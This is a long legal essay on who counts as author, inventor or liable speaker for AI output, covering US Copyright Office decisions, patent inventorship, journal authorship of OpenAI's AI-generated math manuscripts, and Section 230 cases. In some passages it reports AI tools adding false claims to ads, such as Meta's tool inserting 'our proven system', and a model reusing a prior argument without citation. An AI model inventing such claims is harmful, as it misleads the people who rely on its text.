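The U.S. Copyright Office replied that randomness does not by itself prevent registration but does show how much of a picture comes from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different owl pitchers. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture that includes a cake.

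The engraver startled by a thunderclap still makes the mark with their own hand, even if by accident. Frank did not say that people can adopt a picture that someone or something else made. Allen acknowledged that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

On photography, the government cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky. The case gives the government only limited support, because the photographer still had a copyright in the photograph, and photographers do not normally have to disclaim elements such as the sky when they register their work. The better reply to Allen is that a photographer's choice of angle, framing and moment affects how everything in the picture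 looks, while Allen did not claim to have specified even the number of people in his picture.

The number of prompts Allen wrote is weaker evidence of his control than it sounds. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. Allen may well have learned from the results how to word his prompts, but a collector who rejects hundreds of sketches also learns how to ask for the right one, and the artist still draws it. Allen had the most to gain from showing how much of the picture his prompts determined, but he refused to disclose them, saying that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick. As a result, nobody else can check how much they contributed.

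The Colorado court appears not to have ruled. The newest entry in Law360's running list of coverage, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is dated 20 January 2026 and reports that the Office asked the court to uphold the refusal. Any ruling may be narrow. The government argues that the judge should defer to the Office's findings of fact and that, even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration.

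### When the user's own work shows through

A user who starts from their own drawing, photograph or text has a stronger claim to copyright. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing from the head and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result in 2023. The copyright covers the parts of the drawing that survived: the outline of the mask, the position of the features, the arrangement of the stems and the shape of the four leaves. It does not cover the realistic lips and rosebuds or the lighting, which the system added.

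The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast*, a picture Ankit Sahni made by a similar method. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports that Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI app render the photograph in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and that the Office found he had too little creative control over what the app produced. The Office treats the two cases differently because Kashtanova's drawing is clearly visible in the output and Sahni's photograph is not. Sahni sued in California in May 2026. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports his argument that he supplied "the baseline creative elements".

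The Office's comparison resembles the one a court makes in an infringement case, where it looks for what remains of an earlier work in a later one. Heavy transformation helps the maker of the new version in such a case, but it weakens Sahni's claim, because the more the app changed his photograph, the less of the result is his.

This suggests a way to test the refusal. Sahni presumably still owns the copyright in the photograph. Suppose a stranger had put it through the same app and sold the result. If enough of the photograph survived for Sahni to win an infringement suit, it would be odd to deny that his expression is perceptible in *Suryast*, and he should get at least a limited registration like Kashtanova's. If too little survived, the Office was right to refuse registration.

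India's copyright office registered the same picture in 2020 with the app as co-author, then issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later. The picture's Canadian registration also lists the app as an author, and the legal clinic CIPPIC (2025) has asked Canada's Federal Court to cancel or correct it.

### Editing and arranging

Users can also add their own work after the system has finished. Kashtanova used Midjourney to illustrate a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the text, which Kashtanova wrote, and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures on the pages, but not the pictures. Arranging only two or three items is generally not enough for copyright. Copyright can cover a film with AI-generated backgrounds as a whole, but not the backgrounds on their own. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January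 2025. A year later, the government said there were thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

Editing has become harder to separate from prompting. A Midjourney tool lets users mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that part with a new prompt. In the Office's example, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. The Office accepts that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can give users control over individual elements. Whether the changes are creative enough for copyright depends on the case.

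In Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that the dispute does not concern models from early 2025 onwards, some of which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject a whole picture. Someone using a newer system could make the cat ginger, turn its head and remove the human hand while leaving the rest largely the same. After fifty such instructions, that person might have determined much of how the cat looks, although the system would still have drawn all of it.

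The U.S. Copyright Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025 and said that better control might change it. The conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for Allen's 2022 picture than for one that somebody edits this way today. But the Office also noted that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything, which could reduce users' control because the words that guide the picture may not be their own.

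### Europe and Asia

EU courts ask whether a work reflects its author's "free and creative choices". In *Painer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a portrait photographer can make such choices before, during and after the shot, from pose and lighting to developing the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that EU member states shared the view in 2024 that AI output may qualify for copyright only if the human input was "significant". A Czech court held in the same year that an AI tool cannot be an author. Neither position settles how many creative choices a prompt has to contain.

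Chinese courts have ruled both for and against copyright in images made by prompting an AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had used more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court found that these choices expressed his personality. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused protection for Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer had not shown enough creative input. Rulings like the Beijing court's do not bind other Chinese courts.

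The Beijing court had much the same kind of evidence as Allen gave the Copyright Office, though with fewer prompts, and reached the opposite conclusion. Both require an author to be human. The Beijing court treated choosing and adjusting prompts as part of creating the picture, whereas in the US those steps count as ideas and effort. Japan's guidelines, as the U.S. Copyright Office describes them, fall between these positions. They call for a case-by-case judgement that considers, among other things, the number of attempts and how the user selected from the results. In the US, neither factor would make Allen an author.

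The UK, by contrast, protects works with no human author for 50 years. Its 1988 statute gives them to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. For an AI output, that person need not be the user. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a case about the images in a pool video game, an English judge found that the game's designer had made the arrangements, not the player. UK copyright also requires originality, which courts connect with an author's own intellectual creation, and a work without a human author would seem to lack that.

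In 2021, the UK government considered removing copyright protection for computer-generated works. It kept the protection the following year because it could not tell whether repeal would help or harm innovation. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the government began consulting on computer-generated works again in December 2024.

### Output without an author

When two people work on something, any authorship that one doesn't earn usually belongs to the other. The sculptor's additions could belong to the sculptor but not to the charity that commissioned the sculpture. If an AI system had designed the sculpture, the charity would still have contributed only ideas, and nobody could own the rest. The user's claim weakens as the system adds more, but the system doesn't acquire a claim of its own.

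Thaler's lawyers argued by elimination that if the machine cannot be the author, its owner is the only candidate left. This argument works only if every picture must have an author. A UK statute supplies one, but US law has long accepted material without an author, such as the telephone listings in *Feist*. The D.C. Circuit also doubted that leaving machine-made works unprotected would discourage creation. The Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives, and people who use such machines can still own what they create with them.

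Different people could therefore own different parts of passage (b), the summary of three news articles in the publishing-house answer. If the user had asked for fifty versions and picked the best, the summary would still have no author. If the user had pasted in a draft for the assistant to polish, they would own whatever original wording survived. If the user had rewritten the second half by hand, they would own the rewritten sentences, and a rival could freely copy the first half. If the user had arranged the summary with many other texts in a brochure, a rival could still copy the summary alone but not the whole brochure.

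A sentence doesn't show whether a person or a system chose its words, so the U.S. Copyright Office has to rely on what applicants disclose. It learned about Midjourney's role in Allen's picture from press coverage, because the application had not mentioned it. Applicants have some reason to be honest, since a court can later invalidate a registration. The Office cites a 2023 case in which this happened after the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else created.

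## Credit for inventions and scientific results

Copyright protects only expression, but patents and scientific papers reward the idea. Patent law credits an inventor, who is the first owner of the right to stop others from using the invention. A journal credits an author, meaning here the person who gets recognition for a paper and is responsible for its contents. An AI system that solves a hard problem from a short prompt causes difficulties for both ways of assigning credit.

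### Conception

Under US law, an inventor must conceive the invention, which courts define as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied this test in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought that AZT, an existing compound, might treat HIV. They sent it to the National Institutes of Health, where other scientists tested it against the virus in human cells. Makers of generic drugs argued that the testers were joint inventors. The court disagreed for five of the six patents because the company's scientists already had the whole idea and the tests only confirmed that it worked. It distinguished a complete idea from "a general goal or research plan".

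An invention must also be new and not obvious, which examiners decide by comparing it with what was already known. That comparison shows how far the invention differs from earlier work, much as a copyright court compares two texts, but it doesn't identify the inventor. An AI system could design a molecule unlike anything in the chemical literature, and the molecule could still have no inventor because no person thought of it.

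Inventors often work in groups, and no member needs to have thought of everything. *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), a dispute over an artificial lens for the eye, set out what each joint inventor must do. These requirements are known as the Pannu factors:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or to putting it into practice;
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
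- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

An AI system could satisfy all of these requirements as worded. Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his Creativity Machine, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon and named another of his systems, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The court didn't need to decide whether DABUS had conceived anything. It also left open how the law treats inventions that a person makes with an AI system's help.

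The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, but said the case might have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. That remark is uncomfortable because it suggests that Thaler's mistake was to give the machine the credit he thought it deserved. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let him name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. South Africa granted a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only whether the paperwork is in order.

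### From collaborator to laboratory equipment

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system returns a structure that works. In February 2024 the US Patent Office issued guidance that applied the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventorship, to people in the chemist's position, even though an AI system could not be named as an inventor. A human had to contribute significantly to every claim, meaning each numbered statement of what the patent covers. Posing the problem was not enough, and neither was recognizing a good answer, especially if any competent chemist would have recognized it. But the chemist might qualify as an inventor by writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution, by running experiments that substantially changed the molecule, or by training a system for that specific problem.

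The Patent Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and applies the Pannu factors only among humans. A chemist who works alone with an AI system now has to pass the ordinary conception test.

It is unclear whether the new rule makes patents easier or harder to get. Joint inventors can pool their ideas, so each needs only a part of the invention. The chemist has no co-inventor, so if the system supplied a part that the chemist never thought of, the chemist's own conception looks incomplete. That reading makes the rule stricter. But a tool has no ideas that could compete with its user's. Someone who notices an unexpected crystal under a microscope and grasps its use has conceived an invention, and the chemist could claim to have done the same on reading the structure off a screen.

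The microscope comparison seems weak when the system returns the complete solution. If a colleague had handed over the same structure, the chemist would have learned of the invention without conceiving it, and the chemist's own thinking seems no different when the structure comes from the system. The comparison is stronger when the system returns ten thousand candidates and the chemist works out which one matters and why. The Patent Office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names, so inventorship will mostly be disputed years later, when a competitor accused of infringement challenges the patent.

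### What journals ask of an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote the most widely used definition of a scientific author. An author must contribute substantially to the work's design or to its data and analysis, help draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of the work. Accountability includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy. People who meet only some of these conditions go in the acknowledgements.

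A few papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in late 2022. *Nature* and its sister journals ruled this out in January 2023, and the ICMJE followed in May. They reasoned that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity, however much it contributed. Most publishers let researchers use AI systems if they disclose it.

In 2023 an AI system usually contributed some passable prose to a paper. It can now contribute the main result. OpenAI describes one such case in a post about its entries to First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians released to test AI systems. In a physics collaboration, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed a formula, an internal model proved it, and the authors verified it. If a graduate student had proposed and proved the formula, leaving the student off the paper would be misconduct.

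An AI system can draft a text too, and it can print the words "I approve", though an approval is worth little if its operator could get a refusal by rewording the request. Accountability is where the criteria shut it out. A model may be able to find a mistake in its own paper, repair the argument and answer readers' questions, which is most of the labour that accountability involves. But it cannot bind itself to do this next year, and it has no position or reputation to lose if it doesn't. (Whether it could be morally responsible is a separate question.)

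The ICMJE tells researchers not to exclude a colleague from authorship by denying them the chance to revise or approve the text. Giving an AI system that chance would not make it an author, because it still could not be held accountable for the work.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company credited them to "OpenAI" and named no human authors. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to "an internal frontier model" and is also credited to OpenAI.

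People at OpenAI trained the model, gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results. They seem to have contributed little to most of the individual proofs. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released ten results from its model Astra. Humans had prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, according to a company statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

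The model's contribution was substantial by any ordinary standard. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers for new methods and graded each method by whether earlier work contained it. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard for computers to solve even approximately. Xie graded its central device as new because the search found no precedent. Many other devices were new combinations of known tools. The grades are provisional, and an AI system did the initial reading, so a specialist may recognize some of the devices graded as new from earlier work, but mathematicians regularly earn authorship for new combinations of known tools.

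Patent law would treat these results differently, even if theorems could be patented. A person who types in an open problem has a goal but no idea of the solution. If the same model had produced 722 molecules in the same way, it would be hard to name an inventor for most of them.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company posted the notice in its own online repository and revised another fourteen papers within days. OpenAI therefore answered for the error quickly as a company, which is better than nobody answering. But the byline gave readers no individual they could expect to explain what the faulty argument was meant to do, or whether the idea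 behind it could be saved.

More corrections may follow. Liu reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking system he helped build, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints after the company's own model had missed them.

### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI had advice on how to do this from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they chose to set up an independent group. A week before the release, it published recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the field's traditional norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI recommends that a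 mathematician who understands an AI-generated proof publish it and give talks on it in the usual way.

For proofs that nobody understands yet, AGMAI asked for a detailed record of how the proof came about and money to help people understand it, but did not propose an author. OpenAI said it drew on this advice. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at what OpenAI released.

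| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| The number of failed attempts | 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 tried |
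| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

The missing prompts matter most for attribution because a prompt that suggests a strategy may contain the key idea, while one that only states the problem leaves the proof to the model. For all but ten of the results, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's general description.

### Does accountability belong in the definition?

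The best argument for requiring accountability is that other people will build on a paper's claims. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts failed only because they relied on the third. Readers need someone who has a reason to check the claims before publication and who will still be there afterwards, and putting a name on the paper is an easy way to provide that.

Computer-checked proofs weaken this argument, but only partly. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Nobody has to vouch for those steps, although according to Leech and colleagues no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean also cannot check who had an idea first. All ten of the August results had Lean certificates, and they still caused a bitter dispute about credit. One of them concerns how densely balls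 can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Steven Miller argues that this result plagiarized his work, because the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper that he co-wrote and that OpenAI did not credit. Miller's complaint was about credit, but OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and planned small updates to its own paper.

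The model may have arrived at Miller's argument without copying it. That would be a complete defence in copyright, as it is for the second of the two poets in *Feist*, but it changes very little in science. AGMAI asks companies to search the literature and cite whoever introduced an idea, even if the model found it independently. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns in the October papers. Somebody has to do that search and answer for anything it misses, which is another reason to have accountable people.

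The objection to the accountability rule is that it makes bylines an unreliable guide to who did the work. Liu reports that Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. The paper appeared under the name of a mathematician, Tony Feng. This need not mislead anyone who reads how the paper was made, but a hiring committee looking at a list of publications sees only a theorem and a name. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) conclude in *AI and Mathematical Research* that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship or judge someone's competence. They want humans to remain responsible for correctness and human contributions to be as transparent as possible. Thom co-wrote one of the papers whose ideas went into another of the August results.

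Those two demands are compatible, so the objection seems to be to using one list of names for both. Listing the model as an author would credit it for the proof, but would also put it where readers look for someone to contact. Leaving it out reserves the list for people but exaggerates what they did. OpenAI's corporate byline avoids crediting any particular mathematician with a proof, but it doesn't show who chose the problems, wrote the prompts or checked the results.

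Journals already partly solve this problem for large human teams with contribution statements that list who designed a study, who ran it and who wrote it up. Liu does something similar for AI in his notes, where he says that AI tools generated the tables and figures, improved the wording and helped find references, and that he takes full responsibility for the content. If OpenAI had attached such a statement to each of the 722 manuscripts, along with the name of someone prepared to defend it, whether to call the model an author would matter much less.

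## The material contribution test for online content

In a libel suit over passage (c), which falsely accuses a director of stealing royalties, the author is the speaker who is legally responsible for the accusation. In the US, the first question about an online libel is often whether Section 230 applies. This 1996 statute protects online services from liability for what other people post on them.

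Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, which ran online message boards. The court held Prodigy responsible as the publisher of a user's libel because the company deleted some offensive messages. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and said it could not check them all. An earlier ruling had found a rival service, CompuServe, not liable for material it had no opportunity to review before it went up. A service could therefore escape liability by ignoring what its users wrote.

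Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One statement can have several providers, so a website that helped develop a user's libel has no immunity even if the user wrote most of it. The statute does not define "development".

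### A questionnaire and a blank box

Kozinski (2008) gave the leading answer in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, writing for a panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. To join, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and what they preferred in a roommate on the same points. They picked most of these answers from menus, and the site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The form ended with an empty box for "Additional Comments".

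Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that all of this broke housing discrimination laws. The court denied immunity for the questions, the menu answers and the filtering, because the company had designed them and nobody could join without taking part. But it granted immunity for the comments because the company had not told subscribers what to write there, even though some used the box to ask for white roommates only.

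Kozinski defined development as "materially contributing" to the content's alleged unlawfulness, and gave examples of what he meant:

| What the website does | What it adds to the unlawful part |
|---|---|
| A search engine looks for "white roommate" because a user typed it | Nothing |
| A dating site makes users state their race and religion, and one of them enters a libel | Nothing |
| An editor corrects a libel's spelling or shortens it | Nothing |
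| An editor deletes "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" | The accusation |

Three judges dissented in part. Judge McKeown complained that the majority offered "no bright lines" and had put every site with menus and a search function at risk. The table partly addresses her concern, since the dating site has the same kind of menus as Roommates.com and keeps its immunity. Still, nobody can predict the result from the software alone, because the result also depends on which law the plaintiff says the content broke.

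A year later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009), the Tenth Circuit applied the test to a company that had written nothing. Accusearch sold people's telephone records through its website. Customers placed an order, and Accusearch passed it to an outside researcher, who sent back the records. Getting them almost always meant breaking telecommunications law or evading it by fraud or theft. Accusearch argued that others had provided the records, but it had paid for them knowing they were confidential. It lost and had to give up almost $200,000 in profits.

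The Student Press Law Center's *Web site operator liable for encouraging third-party publication of illicit content* (2009) quotes the court's version of the test, under which a service is responsible only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". The law professor Goldman explains in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit* that this wording let the court distinguish an older case in which AOL had republished inaccurate stock prices, because AOL never asked its suppliers for false ones. Tymkovich (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, agreed that Accusearch should lose but thought the majority had unnecessarily stretched the words "responsible" and "development".

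A later case about the gossip site TheDirty.com showed how broadly a court could read "encourages." The site received thousands of anonymous submissions a day. Its founder, Nik Richie, and his staff picked 150 to 200 of them, cut out obscenities and threats, and published them, usually with a one-line joke from Richie underneath. Several posts made sexual accusations against Sarah Jones, a teacher and cheerleader. The trial judge ruled that a site owner who encourages such posts and adds approving comments becomes their developer, and a jury awarded Jones $338,000.

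The Sixth Circuit threw out the award. In *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC*, Gibbons (2014) adopted Kozinski's test and rejected the trial judge's, because many lawful sites also invite complaints and comment on them. She wrote that a material contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful". Choosing a post or applauding it afterwards does not meet that standard. Richie could have been liable for his own jokes, but Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Holds Website Cannot Be Liable for Postings, Reversing Lower Court* notes that Jones had not alleged that they were defamatory.

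Courts still disagree about whether encouraging content counts as materially contributing to it. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a 2025 ruling against EZ Lynk, which runs an app store for car software. The Second Circuit denied the company immunity because it had allegedly recruited and worked with the makers of software that defeats emissions controls. Goldman objects that every app store works with the people whose apps it sells.

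### Only the unlawful part counts

To apply the test, a court first identifies what would make the particular statement unlawful under the plaintiff's claim. In a libel case, that is the false and damaging assertion. In Roommates.com it was the discriminatory preference, and in Accusearch it was the disclosure of confidential records. The court then asks whether the defendant's conduct makes it responsible for that feature. If not, Section 230 bars the claim, often before trial. If so, the defendant loses its immunity, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant broke the law.

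The amount of text a defendant changed is therefore a poor guide to whether it is immune. An editor could rewrite everything in a post except the libel and stay immune, but could lose immunity by deleting the word "not" if that made the post libelous. Accusearch was responsible for records it had not altered at all. In copyright, a small change may be too trivial to make anyone an author, but under the material contribution test, a small change can be decisive if it causes the harm.

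### Snippets, stars and pins

Search engines routinely cut up and rearrange other people's text, and courts have mostly treated the result as still belonging to the people who wrote it. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search result that put his name after words about a case of indecency with a child. He had nothing to do with that case, but the two items were next to each other in a list of Texas cases, and Google's snippet ran them together. The Sixth Circuit granted Google immunity because it was "merely providing access to, and reproducing, the allegedly defamatory text", a passage the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*.

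Courts have also protected automated summaries that contain none of the original words. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a business's star rating, which Yelp calculates from its users' ratings, was not Yelp's own content. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the D.C. Circuit granted immunity to search engines that had turned location details from fake locksmiths' websites into pins on a map.

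Goldman's roundup includes a 2025 ruling against LiveRamp, a company accused of compiling people's online and offline activities into profiles for sale. The court treated the profiles as LiveRamp's content, although the facts in them came from elsewhere. The ruling can be reconciled with the search cases because the plaintiffs objected to the compiling, which LiveRamp had done, whereas a fake locksmith's address is false before a search engine processes it. *O'Kroley* is harder to explain this way, because the damaging impression came from how Google's software joined the two items.

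### Meta's advertising tools

The federal trial court for Northern California has applied these rules to AI tools, but not to a chatbot's answer in any of the cases below. The easiest case was *Ryan v. X* (2024). According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. The case was easy because software that takes a post down adds nothing to the post's content.

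In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the businessman Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements in which scammers impersonated him to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software tools determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The judge found a "quintessential factual disagreement" about Meta's role and refused to dismiss the case.

*Bouck v. Meta* went further in March 2026. The plaintiffs had clicked on advertisements for investment groups and joined the groups on WhatsApp, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company. The shares became nearly worthless. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Seeborg's ruling, including the complaint's allegations about three of Meta's tools. Flexible Format selected the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would work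 best. Dynamic Creative mixed an advertiser's pictures, text and audio into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and make or alter images. The scammers allegedly used the tools to produce at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America.

Seeborg had to assume at this stage that the complaint was true. The advertisements were unlawful because of their false statements, and if Meta's software had written some of those, Meta had contributed to the unlawful part. Whether it had done so was a question of fact, so Section 230 could not end the case yet. Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement aimed at people "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with that phrase, and others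 that promised steady weekly income from "our proven system". The journalist had not written those words, and Seeborg concluded, "It was all Meta."

That is slightly too strong. The journalist supplied the absurd promise of a 10% weekly return, so rewording it added little to the deception. But the journalist did not mention a system or claim that it was proven. The software added that factual claim, which is of the kind that could make an advertisement fraudulent. The experiment does not show that the tool did the same for the scammers.

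On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Scammers had uploaded advertisements with the face of John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, and quotations they had invented for him. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had developed the advertisements by showing them to more people. Seeborg replied that the scammers alone had chosen to use Suddeth's likeness and lie about what he recommended, while Meta's targeting tools were neutral. The two rulings together make the clearest available illustration of the test, since the same judge considered the same kind of fraud on the same platforms, and the main difference was whether Meta had allegedly helped to write the lies. (The Third Circuit is less generous to recommendation software. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), it denied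 immunity for a feed that showed a dangerous challenge to a child.)

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analysed *Bouck*, argue that a generative tool is neutral too, because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user is honest. But Kozinski's neutral tools only carried or searched for what users had supplied. A generative tool can treat every advertiser alike and still write a false sentence that none of them asked for. Their argument works better against Seeborg's reading of *Forrest*, in which merely optimizing an advertisement's appearance was enough to lose immunity, because cropping a picture to get more clicks seems closer to correcting the spelling in a libel than to writing one.

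Baran and colleagues also warn that if Meta is called the creator of an advertisement and not merely a contributor, it could be directly liable for some kinds of false advertising without knowing about it. Someone who helps another person commit fraud is liable only if they knew about the fraud. The claim of assisting fraud in *Bouck* did require knowledge, which Seeborg thought a jury could infer because the advertisements had passed Meta's review and were "facially ridiculous". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that the review was automated, so Meta had no specific knowledge of these advertisements, and that the ruling penalizes the company for having automated review instead of none.

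The plaintiffs' victory lasted less than three months. On 11 June 2026, as Goldman recounts in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 securities law. It bars certain class actions that use state law to complain about false statements connected with buying or selling shares. The plaintiffs had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that argument brought them within the securities law. In July, the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. The March ruling on Section 230 therefore never led to a trial over how much of the advertisements Meta's software had written. It also does not bind other courts. (Baran and colleagues place the case in California's Central District, but the docket on Law360's *Bouck et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) confirms that it belonged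 to the Northern District.)

### Do models only recombine other people's words?

A company that runs a chatbot cannot blame a scammer for the chatbot's output, but it can attribute that output to the training data. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), Jess Miers defended immunity partly because ChatGPT bases its text on billions of pages that other people wrote. If everything in an answer derives from those pages, the argument goes, the answer is information that others provided.

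Volokh replies that human writers also use words that nearly all exist elsewhere, and that they learn how to arrange them by reading. Someone who reposts a libel from another website is generally immune, but someone who assembles a new libel by copying each word from a different page is not, because that person created the accusation. Volokh sees no reason to treat a company's software differently.

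The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* accepts that people remix words too, but argues that the comparison fails at the scale of the internet. Scale did matter to Congress, as Prodigy's 60,000 messages a day show. Scale is a reason to give AI companies some protection, but it does not meet Section 230's requirement that the content come from another provider.

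Volokh's argument is stronger because the material contribution test concerns the unlawful part of the output, while the recombination argument addresses only its words. "Director", "convicted" and "royalties" all appear in the training data, but none of these words is libelous by itself. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* similarly argues that the recombination argument should fail if the false information never existed in any form before the chatbot produced it. The argument has some force where the information did exist. Columbia Journalism Review reports a consensus that Section 230 does not apply to AI at all, which seems too broad for an answer that only quotes or restates what a website published.

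Reason also raises the possibility that the chatbot itself could be the other provider, since its developer cannot predict every answer. The company would then be immune for its own software's statements. Section 230 normally lets the injured person sue whoever wrote the statement, even if that person is hard to find, but here only a program would be left to sue. The statute also defines a provider as a "person or entity", and it is far from clear that a program is either.

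### Applying the test to the publishing-house answer

Passage (c), the invented conviction, is the easiest case. It came from neither a source nor the user, so the company has no other provider to name. Section 230 is a defence that the company has to prove, so the director would not need to search the training data to rule out every source. If the user had instead typed "write that the director stole royalties", the accusation would have been the user's, much as the 10% return was the journalist's. The company might then be responsible only for what the system added, such as a court and a conviction. Even without immunity, the company would be liable only if the director won a defamation case.

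Section 230 would not protect the company from a copyright claim by the novelist over passage (a), the novel's opening paragraph, because the statute does not limit federal intellectual property law, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Suddeth*. If the paragraph libelled a real person and that person sued, the fact that the words are entirely the novelist's would favour immunity. However, Kozinski also wrote that an editor who publishes material that nobody seems to have offered for posting online makes the decision to publish it, and so counts as a developer. A novelist who sold a printed book may not have offered its text for posting online, so the company could be responsible even for a word-for-word copy.

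Passage (b) summarizes three news articles that were already online, so that difficulty is smaller. Suppose one of them said, falsely, that a former employee accused the director of withholding royalties. The assistant could use that sentence in several ways:

| The assistant's version | What changes | Immunity for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the article's sentence | Nothing | Likely |
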